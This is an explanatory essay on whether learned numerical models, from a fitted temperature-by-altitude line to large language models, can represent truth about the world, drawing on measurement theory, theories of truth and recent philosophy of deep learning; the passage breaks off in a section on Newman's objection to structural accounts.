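# Whether learned numerical models can represent truth about the world

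## What a learned numerical model is and what the question asks

A learned numerical model is a set of numbers that some procedure has adjusted to fit data. Astronomers used small ones at the start of the nineteenth century, and the large language models behind today's chatbots contain billions of such numbers. People use both kinds to learn about the world, and they judge both right or wrong. Philosophers of mind, language and science ask whether the numbers can represent the world truly. Researchers can now also study this question experimentally, because they can read and alter the numbers inside a running network. Even a model small enough to work out by hand raises most of the difficulties.

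### A line through four readings

Suppose someone carries a thermometer up a mountain and notes the temperature at four heights. The readings here are invented.

| Height h (km) | Reading (°C) | Value on the line (°C) | Line minus reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 15.0 | -0.2 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| 3 | -4.3 | -4.5 | -0.2 |

The temperature drops by roughly the same amount with each kilometre, so a straight line, T = b + wh, is a reasonable model to try. Its parameters are the temperature b at height zero and the change w per kilometre. Choosing them requires a measure of how badly a line fits the readings, called the loss. In the method of least squares, the loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the reading at each height. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805 for working out the orbits of comets, according to *Linear Regression*,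 a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The loss is 3.66 for the line T = 15 - 6h and 0.16 for T = 15 - 6.5h, and no other straight line does better than the second. The best line is the one whose gaps sum to zero, both as they are and after each is multiplied by its height. For T = 15 - 6.5h, the two sums are -0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 = 0 and 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.

The line misses every reading by 0.2 degrees, so it is not a record of the readings. It replaces four measurements with two numbers, and it also gives a temperature of 5.25 degrees at 1.5 km, where no one took a reading. Those two numbers depend on how errors are counted as well as on the data. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of twenty points on the line y = 2x, one of them mistyped as 10,000. Least squares gives a slope of 22.88, while minimizing the sum of absolute errors gives 2.00.

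Algebra gives the best line directly. Large models need a slower method, gradient descent, which also works for this line. We start with both parameters at zero, work out which small change to each would lower the loss fastest, make that change, and repeat. One small step takes b to 0.525 and w to -0.025, and the sum of squares falls from 321.7 to 300.5. After enough steps the parameters settle at 15 and -6.5. Training a neural network uses the same loop with many more parameters.

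### From two parameters to billions

The fitted line is the smallest possible neural network, a single artificial neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, usually with a constant, then applies a simple function to the sum and outputs the result. That function leaves the sum unchanged in the fitted line, but in larger networks it introduces bends.

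Suppose further readings showed that the air stops cooling above 11 km. No straight line can fit that pattern, but the model can if we add one unit. The unit computes h - 11 and replaces any negative result with zero, and the model adds 6.5 times the unit's output to the line. At 3 km the unit outputs 0, so the model still gives -4.5 degrees. At 12 km the unit outputs 1, so the model gives -56.5 degrees instead of the line's -63.

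This toy network contains three kinds of number that people tend to confuse when discussing larger networks. The 15, the -6.5, the 11 and the second 6.5 are parameters, which are set by training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The 0 or 1 from the extra unit is an activation, which the network computes anew for each input, and the -56.5 is an output.

Language models have the same ingredients in far greater quantity. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Current models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The network takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then revises every list based on the other tokens. For example,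 in "The student chose the class because it was easy", these revisions add information about "class" to the numbers for "it" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026).

The network outputs a probability for each token that might follow. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce a text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Each setting of the parameters thus amounts to a different algorithm for turning a sequence into a set of probabilities, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) states explicitly.

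Pretraining, the longest phase of training, runs this procedure over an enormous body of existing text, which always supplies the actual next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if "all" came next and 2.53 if "that" did. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the token in the text more probable.

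The line's loss compares outputs with thermometer readings, whereas a language model's pretraining loss compares outputs with what people wrote. Jurafsky and Martin list some sentences that a model might have to complete. "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires literary history. "The professor said that" may teach the model to put "he" next, because so many texts do. The same loss applies to all three, so predicting a common falsehood lowers it just as much as predicting an equally common truth.

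A network trained to predict the next token may learn to compute many other things in the process, and only examining the trained network can establish which. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot represent anything beyond text because it only predicts tokens. One of the two mistakes they find in this inference is treating the training objective as a full description of what the system does.

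The other mistake is to forget that training continues after pretraining. Developers next train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where a person or another model preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one such model, describes these stages in the same order. In the later stages, the model's score can depend on whether its answer is correct, not only on how somebody happened to continue a text. This defeats the simple argument that a language model cannot represent the world because it was trained on prediction, but it doesn't prove that the model does represent the world.

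### Vehicles, contents and truth

Researchers who look inside networks often speak of "features". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for that audience, points out that they use the word both for parts of the network, such as a curve detector, and for things in the picture, such as the curve. Philosophers call the item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In the fitted model, the parameter -6.5 could be a vehicle with the content that the air cools by 6.5 degrees for each kilometre of ascent. An activation can also be a vehicle. When the extra unit in the bent model outputs 1, a natural candidate for the content of that activation is that the place lies one kilometre above the level where the cooling stops.

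A content of this kind has a truth condition, which is the way the world must be for the content to be true. The model outputs 8.5 for a height of one kilometre. If the content of that output is that the temperature there is 8.5 degrees, and the temperature is really 8.3, the output misrepresents the temperature. A die that lands on four misrepresents nothing, because its landing has no content. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the capacity for error as what separates a genuine representation from an effect of some cause.

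Philosophers have long asked how something can have content when no fact matches it. The Sophists argued that to judge falsely is to judge what is not, which is to judge nothing, and so not to judge at all. Plato replied that in a sentence such as "Theaetetus sits", one part names a man and another ascribes a state to him, and both the man and the state exist even while he is standing. The model's output can be wrong in the same way, since the input picks out a height and the output assigns it a temperature.

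What it takes for a content to be true is itself in dispute, and three accounts matter most here.

According to the correspondence theory, truth is a relation between what someone believes or states and the way things are. In Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* treats as canonical, a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does.

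Deflationists hold that to call "snow is white" true is just to say that snow is white. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), they deny that true statements share an underlying nature that a theory could uncover.

Pragmatists explain truth through inquiry and action. Charles Sanders Peirce held that the true opinion is the one investigation would settle on if it went on indefinitely, and William James held that true ideas are those that prove dependable and useful. John Dewey, the third main figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), came to speak of what inquiry warrants us in asserting rather than of truth.

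The choice among these accounts affects how much we can conclude from a model's success. James's account comes closest to letting reliable use count as truth, and it faces the objection that some falsehoods are useful. On any of these accounts, it helps to apply "true" to what is represented (the content) rather than to what represents it (the vehicle). The number -6.5 is a vehicle, and only the claim it is used to express, that the air cools by 6.5 degrees per kilometre, can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the parallel point about belief that a state of believing can be true, if at all, only because what the person believes is true.

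### Three questions in one wording

To ask whether learned numerical models can represent truth about the world is to ask several things at once.

One question is whether the numbers have content at all. The pair 15 and -6.5 could equally well describe a prepaid card that starts with 15 euros and loses 6.50 with every ride, and converting the mountain readings to Fahrenheit would change both numbers but not what they describe. The fitted line has content because whoever drew it decided that it describes temperature and height. Philosophers call this derived content, because it depends on people's interpretation. Original content would exist whether or not anyone interpreted it. Nobody assigns a meaning to each of the billions of parameters in a language model, or to the activations they produce, so if these have content, it has to come from somewhere else.

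A separate question is whether such content can be true or only accurate. Accuracy is a matter of degree and can vary from one respect to another, as when a map gets the coastline right and the rivers slightly wrong. The line is false at all four heights if it means that the temperature is exactly 15 - 6.5h, but true at all four if it means that the temperature is within 0.3 degrees of that value. Philosophers disagree about which reading is right for models, and about whether "true" is the right word for them at all.

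The remaining question is whether a network that processes statements has an internal state that tracks truth, meaning an activation or pattern of activations that differs reliably between true and false statements. Experimenters have searched language models for a direction in activation space that does this. A network with such a state would represent which statements are true as it processes them, which is more than having accurate content about rivers or temperatures.

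A model can have an internal state that separates true claims from false ones even when its outputs are wrong. For example, an imaginary machine takes a claim about the temperature at a given height and calculates the gap between the claimed temperature and the value on the fitted line. It prints "true" if the gap is under half a degree and "false" otherwise. The line gives 2 degrees at 2 km, so the gap is 0.2 for a claim of 1.8 degrees and 8 for a claim of 10 degrees. If the two labels are swapped, the machine prints the wrong verdict for both claims, but the gap still separates the true claim from the false one exactly as well as before. The fitted line's own outputs are within 0.2 degrees of every reading, but it has no state that tracks the truth of claims, because its only input is a height.

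The gap tracks truth only for claims about this one mountain, and anyone who knows how the machine works can say what the gap measures. A researcher who found the same quantity among a trained network's activations would not have that knowledge. She could show that it rises with false claims and falls with true ones, but to call it a representation of error, temperature, or anything else, she would also need an account of what makes a number represent one thing rather than another.

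## How numbers come to stand for things

According to one short argument, no such account is possible for the parameters of a model, and the inquiry can stop here:

1. A model's parameters are only numbers.
2. Numbers refer to nothing by themselves.
3. What refers to nothing cannot be true.
4. So a model's parameters cannot be true.

A printed sentence can be true even though ink refers to nothing by itself, and so can a spoken sentence, which is only a disturbance in the air. So the fact that numbers refer to nothing by themselves does not show that a model's numbers cannot represent truth.

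Part of the trouble is the word "only". A printed sentence is only ink in the sense that a chemist who analysed the page would find nothing else on it. But chemical analysis would not reveal how readers and writers of English use that ink. Similarly, the -6.5 in the fitted line has a role in the model. The same number has a different role on a bank statement, and may have none when scribbled on a napkin.

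Neither numbers nor words refer to anything by themselves. The letters of "gift" spell a present in English and poison in German, so reference depends on more than the mark itself. It is fair to accept that a claim about the world cannot be true if it refers to nothing at all, but "gift" does refer to something once a language is in place. So the fact that numbers refer to nothing by themselves does not show that a numerical model cannot represent truth about the world.

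The conclusion is right anyway if read literally, since a parameter is a vehicle for content and not the content itself. But the argument does not support the stronger conclusion that parameters cannot express truths or help to express them, which is needed to show that learned models cannot represent the world truly.

Wallace (2024), in *Learning to Represent*, uses the word "lachrymose" to illustrate the view that marks and noises get their meaning from use. A dictionary defines the word as given to tears or weeping. A colicky baby weeps a great deal, but fluent speakers would find it odd to call the baby lachrymose, though they can't state the rule. On this view, knowing the word means using it correctly, as judged by other competent speakers. An outsider could work out the meaning through what Donald Davidson called radical interpretation, which involves trying out meanings for people's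 noises and marks and keeping the ones that make the best sense of their behaviour.

The comparison between numbers and words refutes the argument that numbers cannot have content, but it doesn't explain how the numbers inside a network would get any. English speakers use words to communicate and correct one another's usage, but nobody uses a language model's individual weights this way.

### What measurement fixes and what it leaves free

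Theorists understand measurement better than any other way that numbers stand for things. The standard mathematical treatment is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published in 1971. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a shorter exposition by Luce and Suppes, starts from comparisons that involve no numbers and examines when numbers can represent them.

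Take a pan balance and a collection of objects. Write a ≿ b when a is at least as heavy as b, and a ∘ b for the two objects placed together on one pan. To measure weight is to find a function f that gives each object a positive number such that

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b, and f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

A representation theorem states conditions under which such a function exists. Some of these conditions can be tested on the balance. For example, the order in which someone loads a pan must not matter, and adding the same object to both pans must not change the result. Others are harder to check, such as the condition that enough copies of a light object will match or outweigh any heavy one. If the conditions hold, arithmetic on the numbers yields correct conclusions about the objects. Someone who knows that f is 3 for one stone and 4 for another can calculate that together they will balance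 a stone for which f is 7.

A uniqueness theorem then states how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. Luce and Suppes prove it for a simple case, a set of objects that all balance one another. A group of n objects must get n times the number given to a single object. So if one person assigns 1 to each object and another assigns 2.5, the second person's number for every group is 2.5 times the first person's. Any two assignments can differ only by a constant factor, as weights in grams and pounds do.

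Different measurement procedures leave different amounts of freedom in choosing numbers, and theorists classify scales by how much they leave. Luce and Suppes give population, age and temperature as examples. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness leaves still more freedom. It rests on a scratch test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explains, and scratching shows only which of two minerals is harder.

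| Scale type | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | The population of California |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Age, length, weight |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature on an ordinary thermometer |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness |

Measurement theorists use this classification to test whether a numerical statement is about the world or only about the choice of scale. They call a statement meaningful, in a technical sense, if it stays true or stays false under every permitted change of scale.

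The fitted line shows how the test works. A Fahrenheit temperature is 32 plus 1.8 times the Celsius one, so the line becomes

32 + 1.8 × (15 - 6.5h) = 59 - 11.7h.

Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both parameters without changing the claim. At 2 km the Celsius version gives 2.0 degrees and the Fahrenheit version gives 35.6, which are the same temperature. Fitting the line in either unit also gives the same result, because converting to Fahrenheit multiplies every squared gap between line and reading by 3.24, so the same line still has the smallest sum of squared gaps.

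Some statements about the numbers fail the test. On the line, the Celsius figure for 1 km is 4.25 times the figure for 2 km (8.5 against 2.0). In Fahrenheit the ratio is only 1.33 (47.3 against 35.6), so "more than four times as warm" describes the Celsius scale, not the mountain. But the drop over three kilometres is three times the drop over one on either scale, and the slope is negative on both. Changing the point from which heights are measured changes the intercept but not the slope. If the climber had measured from a village one kilometre lower, the line would be 21.5 - 6.5h instead of 15 - 6.5h.

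So "-6.5" on its own has no content that could be restated on another scale, while "minus 6.5 degrees Celsius per kilometre" has the same content as "minus 11.7 degrees Fahrenheit per kilometre".

Measurement theory explains how numbers preserve relations among things once someone has specified which things and relations matter. Luce and Suppes acknowledge that this starting point, which they call an empirical structure, is a "drastic reduction of the entire experimental activity". For example, it may consist of a list of sounds and a record of which one a listener judged louder. This mathematical theory does not settle what measurement is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* surveys operationalist, conventionalist and realist accounts alongside it.

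Numbers can also come into use without any such grounding. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed to measure sensation by counting just noticeable differences between stimuli. He assumed that each difference was an equal step in sensation but offered no evidence for this, so Luce and Suppes refuse to call his method representational measurement. The inner weights of a neural network have even less grounding, because Fechner at least knew what he wanted his numbers to measure.

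### Different weights, same function

A network can also be changed without losing what it already represents. We can write the bent model of air temperature as 15 - 6.5h + 6.5 × max(0, h - 11). Engineers call its extra unit, which turns negative results into zero, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If the air also warmed by one degree per kilometre above 20 km, we could account for that by adding a second unit, max(0, h - 20), with a weight of 1 on its output.

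The model adds its two units' contributions, and their order doesn't affect the sum. The unit that responds above 11 km can be first in one copy of the network and second in another, and both copies will give the same temperature at every height. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. We therefore can't tell what a unit does from its position in its layer.

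Different weights can also produce the same output. For an input of 5, a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes 10, keeps it because it is positive, and passes on 30. If the incoming weight is tripled to 6 and the outgoing weight is cut to 1, the unit computes 30 and still passes on 30. For an input of -5, both versions pass on 0. The outputs match because max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z) for any positive c, so dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels the effect of multiplying the incoming weight by c. If the unit also adds a constant, that must be multiplied by c too.

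For the bent model, doubling turns max(0, h - 11) into max(0, 2h - 22) and halves the outgoing weight to 3.25. At 12 km the activation is now 2 instead of 1, and the output is still -56.5 degrees. If the old activation gave the distance above the 11 km level in kilometres, the new one gives it in half-kilometres. Like a ratio scale, a ReLU activation therefore has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit.

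A language model calculates its probabilities from scores. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, points out that these scores can take any value, including negative ones, and that a further function has to turn them into probabilities. The usual function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. The probabilities themselves are on an absolute scale, so doubling them would produce numbers that are no longer probabilities.

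Nobody can therefore tell what a weight stands for from its value alone. A network computing the same function could have a 6 where this one has a 2. It could also have two copies of max(0, h - 11), each with an outgoing weight of 3.25, which together contribute the same amount as one copy with a weight of 6.5. No weight in that network would equal the change in slope at 11 km. Two very different sets of weights can give the same output for every input, which complicates any attempt to measure how close a model is to the truth from its parameters.

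A single weight may still have content. The -6.5 on the Celsius line also changes under a harmless rewriting, and it still means something. The parallel suggests that a weight can have content only relative to the other weights, as a thermometer reading has content relative to a scale. Some combinations of these numbers depend less on such choices. In the bent unit, dividing the constant by the incoming weight and reversing the sign gives 11 before and after the doubling, and multiplying the incoming weight by the outgoing one gives 6.5 both times. If anything in the unit stands for the height where cooling stops, or for how sharply the line bends there, these combinations are better candidates than any one weight.

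A thermometer has its scale printed on it, but each hidden unit in a deep network has its own arbitrary scale. Since a hidden unit usually takes its input from other hidden units, anyone who wants to interpret one weight has to work out much of the network around it.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more sceptical about single units. He points out that adding one training example, changing the size of the training steps or simply training again alters the weights throughout a network. If representation is thoroughly distributed, so that every unit helps to represent everything, he sees no reason to expect any one unit to have a definite content of its own. Retraining does change the weights, but this supports his conclusion less strongly because two runs with quite different weights could differ merely in the order and scale of their units. To show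 that content is arbitrary, one would have to show that the runs still differ after correcting for order and scale.

### How mathematics applies to the world

Philosophers of applied mathematics face the same problem with equations that people wrote on purpose. According to Christopher Pincock's mapping account, a mathematical description of a physical system is correct when a structure-preserving mapping links the system to the mathematics. One example is Königsberg, whose seven bridges joined four pieces of land. In a diagram of the city, each dot stands for a piece of land and each line for a bridge. A walk over every bridge exactly once is possible only if at most two dots have an odd number of lines. All four do, so no such walk exists. The proof about the diagram applies to the city because the two share the relevant structure.

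The fitted line has too much structure for a simple match. At 50 km it gives -310 degrees, which is below absolute zero, so nothing in the world could correspond to it. Otávio Bueno and Mark Colyvan's inferential conception allows for this surplus by dividing the use of mathematics into three steps. In immersion, the user maps the situation into the mathematics, so that a place 1.5 km up becomes the number 1.5. In derivation, the user works entirely within the mathematics and gets 15 - 9.75 = 5.25. In interpretation, the user maps the result back and concludes that the air there is at 5.25 degrees. The return mapping need not be the inverse of the first, so a user can decline to interpret the -310.

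Both accounts rely on a mapping between mathematics and the world. Wallace sees a problem with this idea because a structure-preserving mapping, strictly speaking, relates one mathematical object to another. Before we can say that the line matches the mountain air, someone must have divided the air into places with heights and temperatures. Wallace sees two ways to do this. We could describe the air with another mathematical model, but then we would be comparing two models. Or we could describe it in words, but then the mathematics would depend on those words for its connection to the world. Either way, we can explain how a model represents a system only if we already have a representation of that system.

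Physicists have particular reason to dislike the idea that mathematics must get its meaning from words. Wallace mentions the quark-gluon plasma, a state of matter that nobody seems able to describe without the mathematics of modern theory. If every equation needed an independent verbal description to give it meaning, it would be a mystery how anyone understands such theories.

Wallace accepts the circle but denies that it does any harm, since language contains the same one. Only people who already know what "snow" and "white" mean can learn anything from the statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. Nobody can compare words with the world without using some language to describe it, yet we do not conclude that words mean nothing.

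He supports the comparison by describing how physicists learn general relativity. Students begin with what they know. They learn that the path of a freely moving body is a generalization of a straight line, and that one solution of the equations reproduces Newton's planetary orbits with a small correction. These links are temporary, because they fail where gravity is strong. A student who has mastered the theory no longer needs them and comes to see Newton's theory as an approximation to Einstein's. Her using the theory as other competent physicists do makes it true that she understands it.

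An outsider could describe her understanding differently. Visitors from space with a better theory of gravity than ours, for example, could work out the mathematical structure that human physicists use, then look for a mapping from it into their own theory that makes the best sense of the physicists' behaviour. For Wallace, an interpreted theory is a mathematical structure together with such a mapping. Both ends of the mapping are mathematical, so the puzzle of how a mapping could connect mathematics directly to the world no longer arises.

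Wallace's account answers the objection that mathematics must borrow its meaning from words. The toy example supports this answer, since the climber compared the line with thermometer readings, which already represented the air. The account also explains how one equation can describe both a pendulum and an electric circuit, since the people who use it behave differently in the two cases. But Wallace is deliberately vague about what making the best sense of behaviour involves, and his account assumes that there is someone whose behaviour needs making sense of. For theories in physics, that is the community of physicists. For a network's inner numbers, it would have to be either the network's users or the network itself, and these two choices give quite different answers about what the numbers represent.

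The emphasis on mappings raises another problem. Max Newman objected in 1928 that mappings are too easy to find if any relation counts. Wallace replies that the interpreter's own theory already restricts which relations matter.

### Content from users

When users supply the interpretation, the content is derived. According to Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's DEKI account, this takes denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. Suppose someone draws the fitted line on paper, with a centimetre for each kilometre of height and a millimetre for each degree. The drawing denotes the air on the mountain because its users have decided that it does. It exemplifies some of its own features, which means that it has them and draws attention to them. For example, it exemplifies the line's fall of 6.5 millimetres for every centimetre across, but not the colour of the ink. A key converts this fall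 into a cooling of 6.5 degrees per kilometre, which the user then imputes to the air. If the imputation is wrong, the drawing misrepresents the air but is still about it.

People often explain scientific models by comparing them to maps. In *Maps, models, and representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) do the reverse, using DEKI, which they regard as an account of models, to explain how maps represent. Both models and maps rely heavily on a key to connect their features to what they stand for. Without the legend, a blue line on a map could stand for a river, a railway or a border.

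Scientists now use deep networks to predict weather, protein shapes and material properties, but it is not obvious that these networks have a key for translating their features into claims about the world. Emily Sullivan argued in 2023 that they represent their targets as highly idealized toy models do. A standard toy model is Thomas Schelling's board of counters, in which a counter moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. The counters end up in separate blocks even when each would tolerate a fairly mixed neighbourhood. No real city works this way, but the model supports the claim that mild preferences can leave cities prone to segregation. Sullivan holds that representation depends on how people interpret a model and what they can infer from it, so a network may represent its target without resembling it. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific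 Representation* responds to this view.

Duede agrees that deep networks represent and that they belong with the idealized models. He argues that the numbers going into and out of a network stand for things, such as someone's height in centimetres or points per game, because scientists interpret them that way, and that this is enough to make the network a representation of something. How fine-grained a model's representation is depends on how many of its parts have their own interpretation. In a simple regression, nearly every term has one. He places the lattice gas, an old method of simulating fluids in which particles hop between points on a grid, at the other end of the scale. It reproduces large-scale flow, but anyone who took the grid for a picture of real water would draw false conclusions.

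Duede places deep networks near the lattice gas because he finds the usual evidence for richer content inadequate. One example is a network that predicts how much energy a material releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers had more to do with how elements interact. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, so at most it represents that layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. He is also unconvinced by heat maps that mark which parts of a picture matter most to a classifier. A map may highlight the area around an eagle's beak, but a network can also rely on the blurred background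 typical of wildlife photographs, and it is hard to tell when it does.

Duede says that all this shows a lack of warrant, not a lack of content. His critique also works best against evidence from observation alone, and researchers can also change an activation and see whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. Kieval grants that such methods aim to show that a network uses information about some feature of the world and that this information helps cause its predictions. He still holds that they explain the wrong thing, because they explain the model and give a scientist who wants to learn about proteins nothing in the network that she can reason with.

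Kieval's own case against the toy-model comparison is based on what modellers do. Someone who works with Schelling's board treats the counters as people and the squares as homes, and reasons from one to the other. Someone who works with a deep network enters the data and reads off a prediction. She never has to say what a weight stands for, and the profession has no agreed rules for saying it. Deep networks differ from simpler statistical models mainly in how hard their parts are to interpret, rather than in size. A linear model with thousands of terms is too large to take in as a whole, but the user can still read from each term how the outcome changes with one factor when the others stay fixed. In a deep network, units feed into other units over many layers, and many respond to odd mixtures of features.

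Kieval concludes that deep networks do not represent at all under theories that require users to map the parts of a model onto the parts of its target. He then considers the less demanding theory of Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, who hold that a model represents if scientists are entitled to the conclusions they draw from it. To be entitled to a conclusion, scientists must derive it from the model, say what the model's elements mean, show that the model bears on the question, have sound measurements, and have no evidence that defeats the conclusion. Kieval thinks deep learning can meet all of these conditions except saying what the elements mean. One could drop that condition, as Mauricio Suárez's even less demanding theory might allow, but then almost anything from which people draw conclusions would count as a representation.

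Kieval looks for a solution in the design of networks. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is built to favour distance estimates that obey the triangle inequality, under which the distance between two amino acids cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third. Its designers used their knowledge of the target to restrict what the network is likely to learn, without saying what any weight means. This gives them some reason to trust that the network has picked up real structure. Kieval calls this indirect characterization. He counts only networks that have it as scientific representations, which excludes generic networks that merely predict well.

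The bent line shows both the merit and the limit of the proposal. Whoever adds the unit max(0, h - a) and leaves training to find a has already assumed that the cooling changes at one particular height, so the fitted value of a is easy to interpret. In AlphaFold2, the restriction applies to any three points in space, so it rules out impossible shapes but doesn't identify what a given activation stands for. Kieval accepts that the content of such inner states may remain inaccessible. He offers a reason to trust a model more, but so do predictions that hold up on new data, and it is not clear why only the reason that comes from design should decide whether the model represents the world.

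### What users make of a language model

Language models raise a further problem because their outputs are words, which already mean something to readers. When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant argues that it stands for the word.

Ruyant's argument depends on what fixes the target of a representation. He concludes that norms of appropriate use fix it, and that these norms come from a model's makers, from institutions or from settled practice. Resemblance alone cannot fix the target, since an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. The user's intention is not enough either, because someone who tries to find her way round Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which is still a map of Lisbon.

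Applying this view to language models, Ruyant says that each one represents a class of appropriate texts. The makers define the class by filtering the training data, which they check against trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and by training the model to behave as a helpful assistant. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction in which the user imagines an exchange with a knowledgeable partner and the model supplies appropriate lines. The fiction can become real when a person adopts the text, for example by sending a letter that a model drafted. For Ruyant, treating the output as a direct statement about the world is like using the map of Lisbon in Brussels.

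He gives three reasons for denying that language models represent the world directly. First, many tokens are fragments with no meaning of their own, such as "und", "es" and "ired" from "undesired". Second, developers train the models on texts, not on measurements of the world. Third, developers call them models of language.

None of these is decisive, and Ruyant allows that they are debatable. A sentence can be about Venus even though the letter V stands for no part of the planet, so meaningless parts can make a meaningful whole. Historians know Julius Caesar largely through texts, but what they write is still about him. The name "language model" dates from a time when such systems did little more than predict words.

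A more serious difficulty comes from Ruyant's own theory. If settled practice and makers' aims determine what a model represents, it matters that many people ask language models questions about the world, and that developers now train them partly on problems with checkable answers. Ruyant counts factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate, but he holds that the models are not designed to be accurate about the external world. When developers reward an answer because it is correct, they apply a norm about the answer's subject as well as its wording. By Ruyant's own standard, then, reading such an answer as a claim about the world need not be a misuse.

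Even then, the content would belong to the outputs, which people can read. Users and developers have no settled way of interpreting the activations in the middle layers, and most never see them. If these activations are about anything, their content must come from something else, perhaps from what training has shaped them to do or from a match between their pattern and a pattern in the world.

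## Matching structure and why it is not enough

Mathematicians call an exact match in structure between two sets an isomorphism. For example, the heights 0, 1, 2 and 3 km on the mountain can be paired with their temperatures on the fitted line, which are 15, 8.5, 2 and -4.5 degrees. One place is higher than another exactly when its temperature is lower, so anyone who knows the pairing can work out which place is higher from the temperatures alone. In general, an isomorphism is a pairing in which each item in either set has exactly one partner in the other, and a relation holds among items in the first set exactly when a corresponding relation holds among their partners.

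A homomorphism also preserves relations, but several items may share a partner, and the second set may contain items without one. Measuring weight gives a homomorphism, since two different stones that balance receive the same number. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac 2019) gives the example of linear perspective, where many points in a scene fall on one point of the picture, but the projection still preserves which points lie between which others. Mallory concedes in *Formats of representation in large language models* that homomorphism suits theories of representation better than isomorphism, because two vehicles should be able to have the same content. A network with two copies of the unit max(0, h - 11) has this redundancy. The term "structural correspondence" covers both isomorphisms and homomorphisms.

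### The appeal of structure

Philosophers including Chris Swoyer, Robert Cummins, and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie have explained representation through structural correspondence. According to Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, philosophers who take this approach hold that an inner structure represents an outer one at least partly because the two correspond. Some think that nothing else can produce content, while others allow further sources, such as a correlation between an inner state and an outer condition.

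Their best-known case is the "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in one particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections and so tend to be active together. The pattern of connections among the cells therefore corresponds to the pattern of nearness among the places. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the network also runs "offline", and the animal uses the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the correspondence helps explain how the rat reaches its goal. Nobody has to interpret the cells for this to work, so any content they have would be original.

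The approach is also attractive for language models because it does not seem to require contact with the things represented. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. But relations among its inner states might still match relations among things on the island, and researchers have found this kind of match in language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose study Williams describes, compared the activations that colour words produce in three models with the positions of the colours in a standard three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest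 but statistically significant.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the external world but not its intrinsic character. A year later the mathematician Max Newman objected that someone who knows only the structure knows almost nothing about the world. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) sets out the theorem behind the objection. If R is a relation on a set U, and V is any set with at least as many members as U, then some relation on V has the same structure as R.

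The proof takes three steps:

1. Since V has enough members, pair each member a of U with a different member r(a) of V.
2. Define a relation R′ on V that holds between r(a) and r(b) exactly when R holds between a and b, and holds between nothing else.
3. The pairing now preserves the relation, because we defined R′ so that it would.

If U has several relations, we repeat the second step for each. The proof treats a relation as a set of ordered pairs, as logicians usually do, so any set of pairs counts as a relation.

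Three cities and three objects on a desk are enough to show how this works.

| City | Latitude | Partner on the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 59.9° N | Mug |
| Paris | 48.9° N | Stapler |
| Madrid | 40.4° N | Pen |

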